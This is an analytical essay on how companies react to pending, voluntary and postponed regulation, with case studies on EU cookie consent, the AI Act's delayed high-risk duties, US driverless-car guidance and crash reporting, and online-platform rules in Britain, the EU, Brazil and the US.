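In October 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on *Planet49*, a case about a German online lottery whose website asked visitors to consent to cookies with a box that was already ticked. The Court held that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent, whether or not the cookies contain personal data. It also held that a site must tell visitors how long its cookies last and whether other companies can read them.

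German websites barely reacted at first. A German statute appeared to allow advertising profiles unless the visitor objected, and in mid-2020 only about 10 percent of German sites used a consent platform, the lowest share among the five large countries that Jha and colleagues compared. In May 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the EU ruling in the same lottery case, and the share reached 35 percent by the end of the year. Jha and colleagues attribute the rise to the judgment but did not test other explanations. If they are right, many companies waited for a court in their own country even after the EU's highest court had settled the question.

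French companies waited for a fine before complying with cookie rules. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) examines archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 countries for banners that let visitors refuse as well as accept. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout the period, the share that let visitors refuse rose from 2.94 percent in September 2018 to 30.66 percent in September 2024.

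The French privacy regulator, CNIL, issued a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to follow it. Dimova and colleagues found no marked rise after either date in the number of websites offering a way to refuse cookies. On 31 December 2021, CNIL fined Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, because their banners made refusing cookies harder than accepting them. By March 2022, 16 percent more French websites in the sample offered a way to refuse, and a further 22 percent did so by September, after Google announced that it would redesign its banner.

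One of the study's co-authors works for CNIL, so the regulator has an interest in this result. The method also missed nearly half of the banners researchers found by hand, though this matters less for measuring changes over time than for measuring levels. Across countries, compliance correlated more strongly with published guidance (r = 0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (r = 0.42). Countries that value privacy may produce both more guidance and more compliant websites, but the correlations are a reason not to dismiss guidance based on France alone.

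Private complaints also led to changes. In May 2021 the campaign group noyb filed complaints against 500 websites that used the consent platform OneTrust, and by August 42 percent of those sites had fixed the problems. The proposed ePrivacy Regulation had no visible role in any of these changes. An older binding statute, read together with the GDPR, governed cookies throughout.

In May 2025 an official said that the Commission was considering replacement rules, according to Newman and Brandstätter (2025). The Commission's later Digital Omnibus proposal on data law includes a consent signal that browsers could send to websites, which would give legal force to an idea close to Do Not Track.

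### The AI Act before its first deadline

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting on different dates. Its most demanding rules cover two groups of high-risk systems. The first is systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and the second is AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that their systems comply with the law. These duties were to start in August 2026 for the first group and a year later for the second.

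The Commission set up the AI Pact, in effect a stopgap code, to encourage companies to prepare early. More than a hundred companies signed on its first day, 25 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024), and more than 230 have now signed. Each promises to adopt a strategy for governing AI, to identify systems likely to count as high-risk and to improve its staff's understanding of AI. Over half of the signatories made further promises, such as labelling AI-generated content.

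The pledges are not legally binding. The European Commission's list of signatories includes Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI, but not Apple, Meta, Anthropic or the French developer Mistral. The reported results are also vague. According to the Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, all signatories "initiated internal processes" to meet the three promises. A company can do that by appointing a committee, and the claim is based on the companies' own reports. As with the 33/50 Program for toxic chemicals, the number of signatories is weak evidence that the Pact changed anything.

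Companies that wanted to go further had no complete technical specifications to work from. The final text of the AI Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. If a provider follows such a standard, its system is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. In January 2026 the standards were still incomplete, and firms could not tell exactly which specifications they had to meet, according to *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

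Surveys of readiness give a mixed picture.

- In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte questioned 500 managers in German companies. Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) reports that 48.6 percent of the companies had not seriously engaged with the act and 26.2 percent had begun to. Yet 35.7 percent felt well prepared, so some managers apparently felt ready before they had started. Tech Monitor gives the details of the sample.
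- About a year before the August 2026 deadline, 64 percent of companies in a survey by the data provider CRIF, the consultancy EY and Business Circle had taken little or no action, Vienna.at reported. In the same survey 73 percent saw a high or very high need to change their AI systems.
- Another EY survey found that over 70 percent of medium and large Polish companies were taking steps to comply, 13 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to Poland Insight (2026).
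- Most organisations in an academic survey from July 2026 were still at an early stage and relied on manual checklists, according to *From Obligation to Specification* (2026). It had only 15 respondents.

Deloitte, EY and CRIF sell services to companies that need to comply, so they have a reason to stress how much work remains. Companies that report "taking steps" may also have done very little. A practitioner who had assessed about a dozen organisations wrote in IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that teams spend weeks debating whether the law treats them as a provider or as a deployer, meaning a user of someone else's system, and then stop. Even so, the surveys all found that preparation was far from complete.

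### The Digital Omnibus moves the date

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the start date for systems in sensitive uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays with the standards and with the national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules.

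Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* stressed that other duties kept their dates. The bans on certain uses and the rules for general-purpose models already applied, and most transparency duties started on 2 August 2026. Providers of generative AI that was already on the market got four more months, until 2 December 2026, to mark its output as artificial.

For eight months, companies faced two possible deadlines under a law that had already passed. The original date remained in force, so a prudent firm had to work towards it, even though everyone could see that it would probably change. This uncertainty came in the months when GDPR experience suggests that most firms would have started preparing in earnest.

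There is no good evidence yet on how companies that had prepared early reacted. The amendments changed the law's content as well as its dates, so these companies stood to lose some of their preparatory work. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, so some systems that a company had classified as high-risk may no longer qualify. They also moved AI in machinery out of the main high-risk regime. The Commission will write the corresponding requirements into the EU's machinery rules instead, though manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until machinery has its own. Lawmakers also replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, which matched one of the Pact's three promises, with a duty to take measures that support such understanding.

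A firm that had only listed its AI systems and documented how they work probably lost little, because it will need the same records in 2027. One that had redesigned a product to fit the old text may have to pay for another redesign, which raises the break-even probability for early compliance. Competitors that had waited avoided both expenses for another 16 months.

The postponement also gave companies more time to qualify for an exemption. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the start date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company can therefore gain more by releasing a product before December 2027 than by making it compliant before then. The exemption may not last long for many AI systems because software changes often, but it is valuable to makers of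 equipment that stays the same for years.

Whether companies trust the next deadline depends on what they think caused the delay. The Commission had first suggested starting the duties once the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. The final law sets fixed dates, which are clearer but do not ensure that the standards will be ready. Under the preamble, the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delays. If the standards are late again in 2027, the argument for a second postponement will be the same as for the first. Raposo (2026), a critic who considers the high-risk rules excessive, concluded in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels had "only bought (itself) more time".

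### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win damages. In certain cases a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, or presumed that the company's fault had caused the harm unless the company showed otherwise. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* told businesses that documentation would therefore become very important.

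The proposed directive never came close to adoption. Governments held only preliminary discussions, and the European Parliament's committee on the internal market called it premature and unnecessary (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). The Commission announced the withdrawal in February 2025, just after US Vice President JD Vance had criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), American pressure may have mattered, but the directive's prospects were already poor. Some legislators and governments tried to save it, but the Commission confirmed its decision that summer (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*).

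No company is known to have prepared specifically for this directive, and any preparation would be hard to recognise. The directive set no duties that a firm could meet in advance. It changed what would happen in a lawsuit, and the sensible response was to keep good records, which the AI Act already required for high-risk systems. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, gives companies another reason to keep them. Member states must apply it to products sold from 9 December 2026. A company with thorough AI records in 2025 could have kept them for any of the three laws, so the lack of known preparation is only weak evidence that companies ignore unsettled proposals.

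### Lobbying after the text is final

The second half of the hypothesis, that firms stop lobbying and start preparing once a law is final, fits the AI Act badly because companies kept lobbying while they prepared. According to the Commission, feedback from the AI Pact informed the Omnibus proposal, so a scheme for early compliance also gave companies a way to influence changes to the law. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that even after the postponement, industry complained that the EU was cutting rules too slowly, while digital rights groups thought the cuts went too far. An adopted law is harder to change than a draft, but companies can still hope to change it until it applies.

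The slow start on the AI Act is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears from the surveys. Deloitte surveyed German companies roughly two years before the deadline, and most websites had not acted that long before the GDPR's deadline either. The rush to comply with the GDPR came in the final month. Nobody can know whether companies would have rushed to comply with the AI Act in July 2026, because by then they had good reason to expect the deadline to move.

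The cookie cases suggest that companies also need to expect enforcement. Websites had a binding rule and a clear EU judgment, and in France a compliance deadline, yet many changed only after a national court or regulator had acted against a similar company. Companies prepared for the GDPR before May 2018, when none had yet been fined under it, so the prospect of a fine can be enough when the penalty is large and regulators seem likely to use it. In 2026, fines for breaching the AI Act's high-risk duties were a remote prospect, because some member states had not yet set up the authorities that would impose them.

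## Driverless cars under federal guidance, 2016–2026

American regulators had much stronger powers over cars than over websites long before driverless cars existed. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 lets the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) set vehicle standards, investigate defects and order recalls. Manufacturers certify their own cars, which need no federal approval before sale.

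Federal standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, while states license drivers. No federal standard measures how well software drives, so a car with a steering wheel and pedals can meet every standard and still carry passengers with no human driver. A vehicle without those controls usually needs an exemption, which NHTSA can grant for at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer.

### Nine years of federal bills

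In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote. It would have barred states from regulating the design and performance of driverless cars and raised the exemption limit in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year. It would also have required developers to submit safety assessments, which NHTSA was then only requesting.

A Senate committee approved a similar bill, the AV START Act, that October. Several Democratic senators then held it up because they objected to displacing state rules before any federal standard for automated driving existed. Some also wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration. The sponsors failed to attach the bill to a spending package in December 2018, and both bills lapsed the next month. Later House versions did not become law either.

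The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of driverless vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It began with a sponsor from each party, but the Democrat, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against it, Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported. A subcommittee advanced the bill 12–11 on 10 February, the last action listed in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026).

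Legislation on driverless trucks has advanced further, because a different committee handles it. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62–2 for a $580 billion highway bill that includes the first federal framework for driverless trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the framework's main requirement, although only the committee, not the full House, had voted. Manufacturers would have to show, through a documented "safety case", that a driverless truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write that standard.

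The highway bill was still not law in mid-November, according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. Safety and transit groups want the new Democratic majority to start again, but Rick Larsen, the likely next chair of the committee, has refused. The highway bill and the SELF DRIVE Act will both lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. If they lapse, a comprehensive federal law on driverless cars will have been pending for more than nine years.

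### The voluntary safety self-assessment

NHTSA published its first policy on automated vehicles in September 2016. The agency asked developers to send it a letter covering 15 safety topics and said it might later make the letters compulsory. A year later, under the Trump administration, it replaced that policy with voluntary guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (NHTSA, *Automated Driving Systems*). The new guidance cut the list to 12 topics, leaving out privacy and ethics, and invited each developer to publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" instead of writing to the agency.

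In a self-assessment, a company describes how it handles matters such as testing, cybersecurity and what the car does when its software fails. It also defines the roads, speeds and weather in which the car is meant to operate. NHTSA links to the document but doesn't approve it, and a company that publishes nothing faces no penalty.

The best count comes from NHTSA, which had to justify the scheme to the White House budget office in early 2025. Its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* identified 59 developers of automated driving systems, 27 of which had published an assessment or a safety web page. NHTSA knew of none that had updated its full assessment, though two had added an appendix. The agency now expected four assessments a year, down from its earlier estimate of 20.

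Cost doesn't explain the low number of published assessments. NHTSA estimated that each one takes 600 hours of work, which comes to about $70,000, a trivial amount for a company building a driverless car. Some of the 32 companies that had published nothing may have been too new to have much to report.

NHTSA's records are also imperfect. Its table of publication dates starts in 2018, although Waymo, the Google sister company that now leads the American robotaxi market, published a report in 2017 and has since issued newer versions. In August 2026 the index on NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* page linked to 26 companies and named nine others whose links no longer worked, including Uber and Lyft. Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Texas since 2025, appeared on neither list.

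Reviews of the self-assessments were mixed. Soon after NHTSA issued the guidance, Consumer Watchdog complained in *Companies’ Failure to Publish Robot Car Safety Self-Assessments* that only Waymo had published anything, and compared Waymo's report to a "marketing brochure". The Eno Center for Transportation's *New Automated Vehicle Safety Self-Assessment from BMW Reveals AV Technology Progress* found that assessments had generally become fuller over time and called BMW's one of the most thorough.

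Two safety bodies told NHTSA in 2024 that the scheme was too weak. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, pointed out that the guidance did not ask companies how they would share crash data, so outsiders could not test their safety claims. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot write rules, wanted NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and judge whether they were adequate. The board first recommended this after investigating the March 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Uber published its self-assessment that November.

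NHTSA rejected both suggestions. It answered that the self-assessment followed the 2017 guidance, so any change would require revising that guidance, and no revision was under way. The guidance had stood unchanged for more than seven years while the industry went from test drives to paid service, even though supporters of soft guidance value it because officials can update it faster than a statute.

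The Department of Transportation has since produced another strategy, which replaces its earlier series of policy statements. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026), the department promises the first safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive. The strategy creates no binding duties, according to *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026). NHTSA is also preparing a successor to the 2017 guidance. The new guidance will again be voluntary and should cover remote operation and software updates.

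### Compulsory crash reports

In June 2021 NHTSA stopped relying on what companies chose to publish about crashes and issued a Standing General Order requiring crash reports from 108 companies that made or operated vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The order rests on NHTSA's explicit power to demand information when it looks for defects. The agency did not have to stretch its statute because a driverless car is plainly a motor vehicle, whereas in 2026 the government turned to export controls to act against an AI model.

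The original order worked as follows.

1. A company had to report a crash if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.
2. It had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone or sent someone to hospital, and had to file a fuller report after ten days.
3. It reported other crashes involving automated driving systems once a month.
4. A company that failed to report risked a penalty of about $23,000 a day, up to nearly $115 million.

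NHTSA published the first results in June 2022, covering about ten months. Companies reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance, which carmakers were already selling to the public and which requires a human to keep watching the road. Tesla accounted for 273 of them. Companies also reported 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, including 62 from Waymo and 23 from Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. Six people died in the driver-assistance crashes, while only one of the 130 automated-driving crashes caused a serious injury, although public debate had focused on robotaxis.

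The figures did not show which system was safer. The order did not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles had driven, so nobody could calculate crash rates from the reports alone. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, which helps it learn of crashes that another manufacturer might never hear about.

In December 2024 Reuters reported that advisers to President-elect Trump had recommended scrapping the order, which Tesla would have welcomed. NHTSA instead kept it in April 2025 and trimmed the requirements it considered duplicative, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DOT Introduces Automated Vehicle Framework as Part of Innovation Agenda*. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash solely because the car was towed, or a robotaxi crash that caused only minor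 damage. The highway bill would direct the Department of Transportation to make the order permanent for trucks. Until Congress passes such a provision, a later administration can withdraw the order without a congressional vote.

### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

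California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise initially showed it a video of the crash that ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging, and that the department learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. The company's written reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order omitted the dragging.

| Date | Who acted | Power used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
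| 24 October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | state permits for driverless operation | immediate suspension |
| 24 October 2023 | California Public Utilities Commission | state permit to carry passengers | suspension |
| November 2023 | Cruise, during an NHTSA investigation | federal recall law | new software for 950 cars |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | state power to fine | $112,500 |
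| September 2024 | NHTSA | federal crash-reporting order | $1.5 million and a consent order |
| November 2024 | US Justice Department | criminal law on false records | $500,000 and three years of supervision |

None of these steps needed a new law on driverless cars, but their effects differed greatly. California suspended Cruise's state permits within 22 days of the crash, which ended its driverless service there. Cruise paused the service in the rest of the country two days later, so its cars were already off the road by the time of the recall. The fines came to about $2.1 million, compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

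California had leverage because it required a permit in advance. A state without that requirement would have had to rely on NHTSA, whose investigation had only just begun, or on Cruise's own decision to stop. The reporting order did not prevent Cruise from filing an incomplete report, but it made the omission an offence. Leaving the same facts out of a voluntary self-assessment would have broken no reporting rule.

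### Was guidance enough?

Supporters of light regulation have a reasonable case. NHTSA argued in its 2025 filing that no single standard could measure every company's approach to safety, because the technology was changing quickly. Tim Wu's warning about writing formal rules too early would probably have applied to a binding standard in 2016. Without one, Waymo grew from a test programme into a commercial service with thousands of cars.

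Waymo's safety record also looks good. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driving without a human at the wheel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found far fewer crashes that caused injuries. The company has an interest in this result, but the study counted Waymo's crashes from reports that NHTSA had made compulsory, so outsiders can check the count. The strongest evidence that driverless cars are safe therefore depends on a reporting requirement that NHTSA imposed after guidance had failed to produce such data.

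The industry's growth under federal guidance is weak evidence that guidance alone is enough, because Waymo also needed permits in California and faced recalls everywhere. The industry itself considers the present arrangement insufficient. In *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026), Farrah asked the Senate, on behalf of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, to put a comprehensive federal framework into the highway bill. At the same hearing, Senator Ted Cruz blamed missing federal standards and conflicting state laws for slow adoption, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*. Both were arguing for a bill, and the SELF DRIVE Act would limit state and local authority. Carmakers made a similar request over emissions in the 1960s, according to Elliott, Ackerman and Millian.

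The order's effect on the amount of information available is easier to establish than any effect on safety. After regulators had invited self-assessments for more than seven years, fewer than half of the known developers had published one, and those documents described intentions and methods. The order applied to 108 companies at once and produced crash data within a year. Some of the increase in information after 2021 came from having more cars on the road, but that doesn't explain why Tesla, which never appeared in the voluntary index, reported hundreds of crashes under the order.

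The weakness of recalls is that they usually follow a mishap. Waymo recently recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after its vehicles drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Its cars have also repeatedly failed to stop for school buses.

NHTSA is now warning developers while it works on a rule. In July 2026 its head, Jonathan Morrison, told developers to stop their cars from obstructing emergency crews and said the agency would meet with them about it. Members of Congress introduced a narrow bill on the same problem. According to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer 2026), the bill would require emergency hotlines and enforceable performance standards. NHTSA also plans tests of how automated cars behave on the road. Morrison wants binding standards in place before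 Trump's term ends in January 2029, but the agency is still preparing to ask for public comment.

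## Online platforms while bills waited, 2017–2026

In 2017 few governments had powers over social networks comparable to those of American car safety regulators, who could order the recall of a faulty robotaxi without waiting for Congress. Most governments had written their rules for online platforms in the 1990s and 2000s, when lawmakers worried that lawsuits over users' posts would ruin young internet companies. Germany passed a law in 2017 that let authorities fine large networks for mishandling complaints about illegal posts. Britain, the EU, Brazil and the United States spent years on their own bills, while privacy regulators, judges and juries made many of the rules.

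### Britain's interim codes and its children's code

The British government began work on online safety with a consultation paper in October 2017. Its *Online Harms White Paper* of April 2019 proposed that platforms owe their users a legal duty of care, with a regulator to enforce it. A draft bill followed in May 2021 and the bill itself in March 2022. The country then changed prime minister twice in one year, and ministers dropped the most disputed part, which covered material that was legal but harmful to adults. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, and its first main duties applied in March 2025, almost six years after the white paper.

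In December 2020, the government published two voluntary codes, one on terrorist content and one on child sexual abuse. It meant them to last until Ofcom, the communications regulator, could issue codes under the new law. The code on child sexual abuse built on 11 principles that Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had agreed in March 2020 after consulting six technology companies.

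There is little evidence that these codes achieved anything. The government does not appear to have published a count of the companies that followed them or any measure of their effect. The largest platforms were already doing much of what the codes recommended. Microsoft had offered a tool for recognising known abuse images since 2009, and the main social networks had been sharing digital fingerprints of terrorist videos since 2017. Small services that had done nothing before 2020 received advice but no new incentive to follow it.

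The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, had more effect with a children's code it wrote under a different law, the Data Protection Act 2018. When Parliament passed the act, Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, won an amendment requiring the ICO to write design standards for online services that children are likely to use. The code's 15 standards include giving children the most private settings by default, switching off location tracking and avoiding design tricks that push children to reveal more about themselves.

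The children's code came into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to adapt. Several large platforms changed their products during that year. A company that ignores the code doesn't automatically break the law, but the ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has complied with data protection law. The ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue for breaking that law.

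- In January 2021 TikTok made the accounts of users aged 13 to 15 private by default.
- In July 2021 Instagram did the same for new users under 16, and Facebook restricted how advertisers could target people under 18.
- In August 2021 Google made teenagers' YouTube uploads private by default and switched off autoplay for them. TikTok stopped sending them notifications late in the evening.

Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the ICO, later counted 128 changes to protect children that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced from 2017 to 2024, with a peak of 42 in 2021. His count gives minor settings and major redesigns equal weight, relies on the companies' own announcements, and can't measure whether children were better off. Other pressures also peaked in 2021, when American attorneys general were campaigning against a planned version of Instagram for children. Even so, several of the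 biggest changes came within two months of the British deadline, much as websites had rushed to rewrite their privacy policies before the GDPR applied. Many of them also applied worldwide.

Ofcom also had a narrower binding power over video-sharing services based in Britain, including TikTok and Snapchat, which it supervised from November 2020 under British rules implementing an EU directive. It could demand information from them, and in 2024 it fined TikTok £1.875 million for supplying inaccurate data about its parental controls. The ICO had fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for using the data of children under 13 without their parents' consent between 2018 and 2020, before companies had to follow the children's code.

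Data protection law therefore governed children's use of platforms in Britain more than the government's online safety policy did, although it covered only matters involving personal data. The ICO could tell a platform to make a child's account private, but it had little authority over bullying or videos that encourage self-harm, which were among the main reasons for the white paper. British users depended on the platforms' own policies to address these problems until 2025.

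### Europe's temporary scanning law

In the EU, the law that was about to expire allowed companies to scan messages for images of child sexual abuse. Many email and messaging services do this, mostly by comparing each file's digital fingerprint with those of known images. On 21 December 2020, a new telecommunications law brought these services under the ePrivacy Directive, which protects the confidentiality of messages. This left scanning that companies had done for years without a clear legal basis. Facebook stopped scanning in the EU, while Google and Microsoft continued.

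Lawmakers responded with a derogation, an exemption from part of the directive, that allowed services to scan voluntarily for abuse material under certain conditions. It applied from August 2021, and its sunset clause would end it on 3 August 2024 unless lawmakers renewed it. The EU expected to have a permanent law by then.

The European Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022. It would have let courts and authorities order a service to scan, even if the service encrypted its messages so that only sender and recipient could read them. Opponents called the proposal "Chat Control" and argued that nobody could scan encrypted messages without weakening privacy for everyone. The Parliament decided in 2023 that encrypted messages should be exempt. Member governments were deadlocked until late 2025, when they agreed on a version without compulsory scanning.

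Lawmakers needed the temporary law for longer than they had planned. A first extension moved its expiry to 3 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Applicability of the Derogation from ePrivacy Directive*. The Commission then proposed another two years, and the member governments agreed. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*, however, members of the Parliament voted by 458 to 103 to extend the exemption only until August 2027 and to exclude encrypted messages.

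Talks between the institutions failed. Freshfields' *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026) linked the breakdown to the deadlock over the permanent law. On 26 March the Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to a second European Parliament press release. The exemption lapsed eight days later, although a large majority in the Parliament had supported some form of extension earlier in March.

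Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced on 4 April that they would continue scanning despite the expiry of the ePrivacy derogation, and blamed the EU for an "irresponsible failure", according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*. Lawyers described the companies' legal position as a grey area, and Tar (2026), in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning*, reported that court challenges had become more likely.

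The gap lasted 17 weeks, until a new regulation restored the exemption on 31 July 2026. The exemption now runs until 3 April 2028, and negotiations on the permanent law continue. In *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, uses an earlier gap to argue for a permanent law. In the 18 weeks after the rules changed in December 2020, reports of abuse from accounts in the EU fell by 58 percent.

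That figure is a poor guide to 2026. Facebook, then by far the largest source of such reports, stopped scanning in 2020, but its parent company did not stop this time. The fall does show how much the system depended on how one company interpreted an unclear law. The IWF is right that fewer reports don't mean less abuse. For the same reason, a high number of reports can't show how much abuse the scanning prevents, which is part of what privacy campaigners dispute.

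Meta may have reacted differently in 2026 because the risk of punishment looked smaller. Both the Commission and the member governments wanted scanning to continue, so a regulator who fined a company for it would have faced strong political criticism. The companies also had good reason to expect lawmakers to restore the exemption soon. Smaller services without large legal departments would still have reason to worry.

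Lawmakers often add sunset clauses to force themselves to return to a subject. Here the clause gave the Parliament's privacy advocates some leverage over scanning, since they only had to vote against the new legislation their opponents needed. The clause made lawmakers negotiate repeatedly over the extension, but it did not produce a permanent law on time, and the dispute about encryption stayed open.

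### Brazil's Supreme Court rewrites Article 19

Brazil already had a general internet statute, the Marco Civil da Internet of 2014. Under its Article 19, a platform was liable for damage caused by a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove the post. The article's stated purpose was to protect free expression and prevent censorship. Until a judge ruled, a platform could decide for itself whether to act on a complaint, and it faced no liability for leaving the post online. For intimate images published without consent, Article 21 required only a notice from the person shown, not a court order.

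Pressure to change this rule grew with concern over disinformation. In June 2020 the Senate passed Bill 2630, which Brazilians usually call the "fake news bill". It would have imposed transparency and moderation duties on large platforms. The lower house scheduled a vote for 2 May 2023. On 1 May, Google placed a link on its Brazilian home page to a text criticising the bill. The bill's supporters withdrew it the next day when they saw they might lose. In April 2024 the speaker of the house, Arthur Lira, abandoned the text and promised a new working group.

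The Supreme Federal Court then took up two appeals that had been waiting for years, one about a fake Facebook profile and the other about a page insulting a teacher on Orkut, Google's defunct social network. On 26 June 2025 the court held by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, as Machado Meyer's *Brazilian Supreme Court changes platform liability regime* reports. The court's summary of the new rules, which Brazilian lawyers call a thesis, binds every court in the country in such cases, according to Itabira Online, a local news site.

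Under the new rules, a platform's liability depends on the kind of content, how the platform learned of it and whether the platform promoted it, according to the law firm BMA.

| Content | Before June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate images published without consent | liable after a notice | unchanged |
| Defamation and insult | liable after disobeying a court order | unchanged |
| Other crimes and unlawful acts | liable after disobeying a court order | liable after a notice |
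| Copies of a post that a court has already found offensive | new court order needed | a notice is enough |
| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and bot networks | liable after disobeying a court order | presumed liable, unless the platform acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Mass circulation of the gravest material, such as terrorism or child sexual abuse | liable after disobeying a court order | liable for systemic failure, even without a notice |

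The old rule still applies to defamation because a platform can seldom tell whether an accusation is true, and politicians could otherwise get criticism removed by sending notices. It also still applies to private messaging and email. Artigo 19 (2025), a free-expression group named after an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not the Brazilian statute, notes that the rule for intimate images, once an exception, now applies to most unlawful content. A single illegal post doesn't establish systemic failure. The plaintiff has to show that the platform lacked adequate measures to prevent or remove such material.

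The majority based its decision on an omission in the law. Under Brazilian constitutional doctrine, a statute can violate the constitution by protecting a right too weakly as well as by restricting one. The majority held that Article 19 was incomplete because requiring a court order in every case left fundamental rights and democracy without enough protection. The judges kept the article for some content and wrote additional rules for the rest. They said these rules apply until Congress legislates, and called on it to do so. Bill 2630's failure was the political background, but the legal argument did not depend on a bill ever having been proposed.

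Justices André Mendonça, Edson Fachin and Nunes Marques dissented and would have kept Article 19 intact. Mendonça held that platforms are not responsible for how their users exercise free expression. The essay *Dissidentes na era digital* notes that his opinion also defended citizens' right to distrust institutions. That defense came after Brazilian courts had ordered platforms to remove posts attacking the courts themselves. Fachin thought prior review by a judge was the proper way to reconcile free speech with liability. Nunes Marques thought any change should come from Congress.

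The dissenters had a strong point about incentives. A platform that may have to pay for a post it leaves up, but seldom pays for one it wrongly removes, will tend to remove doubtful posts. The majority responded by requiring platforms to adopt rules that include a fair complaints procedure and to publish yearly transparency reports. These requirements are too recent for good evidence on whether they offset the incentive.

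The court has continued to add detail to its rules. It gave large platforms 60 days to introduce protections for users, including barriers between minors and content that encourages self-harm, and required them to have legal representatives in Brazil, Itabira Online reported. Congress has still been able to pass a narrower law. In September 2025, weeks after an influencer's video about the sexualisation of children drew tens of millions of views, Brazil adopted a statute on the protection of children online. Brazil has no general statute to replace the court's rules.

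### Section 230 and the design lawsuits

American platforms have had stronger protection than Article 19 gave. In 1995 a New York court held that an online service could be liable for a user's post because moderating its message boards made it resemble a publisher. Congress thought this would punish companies for removing offensive material, so Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects good-faith moderation. A platform is protected even if it knows about a harmful post and ignores it. The main exceptions concern federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, sex trafficking.

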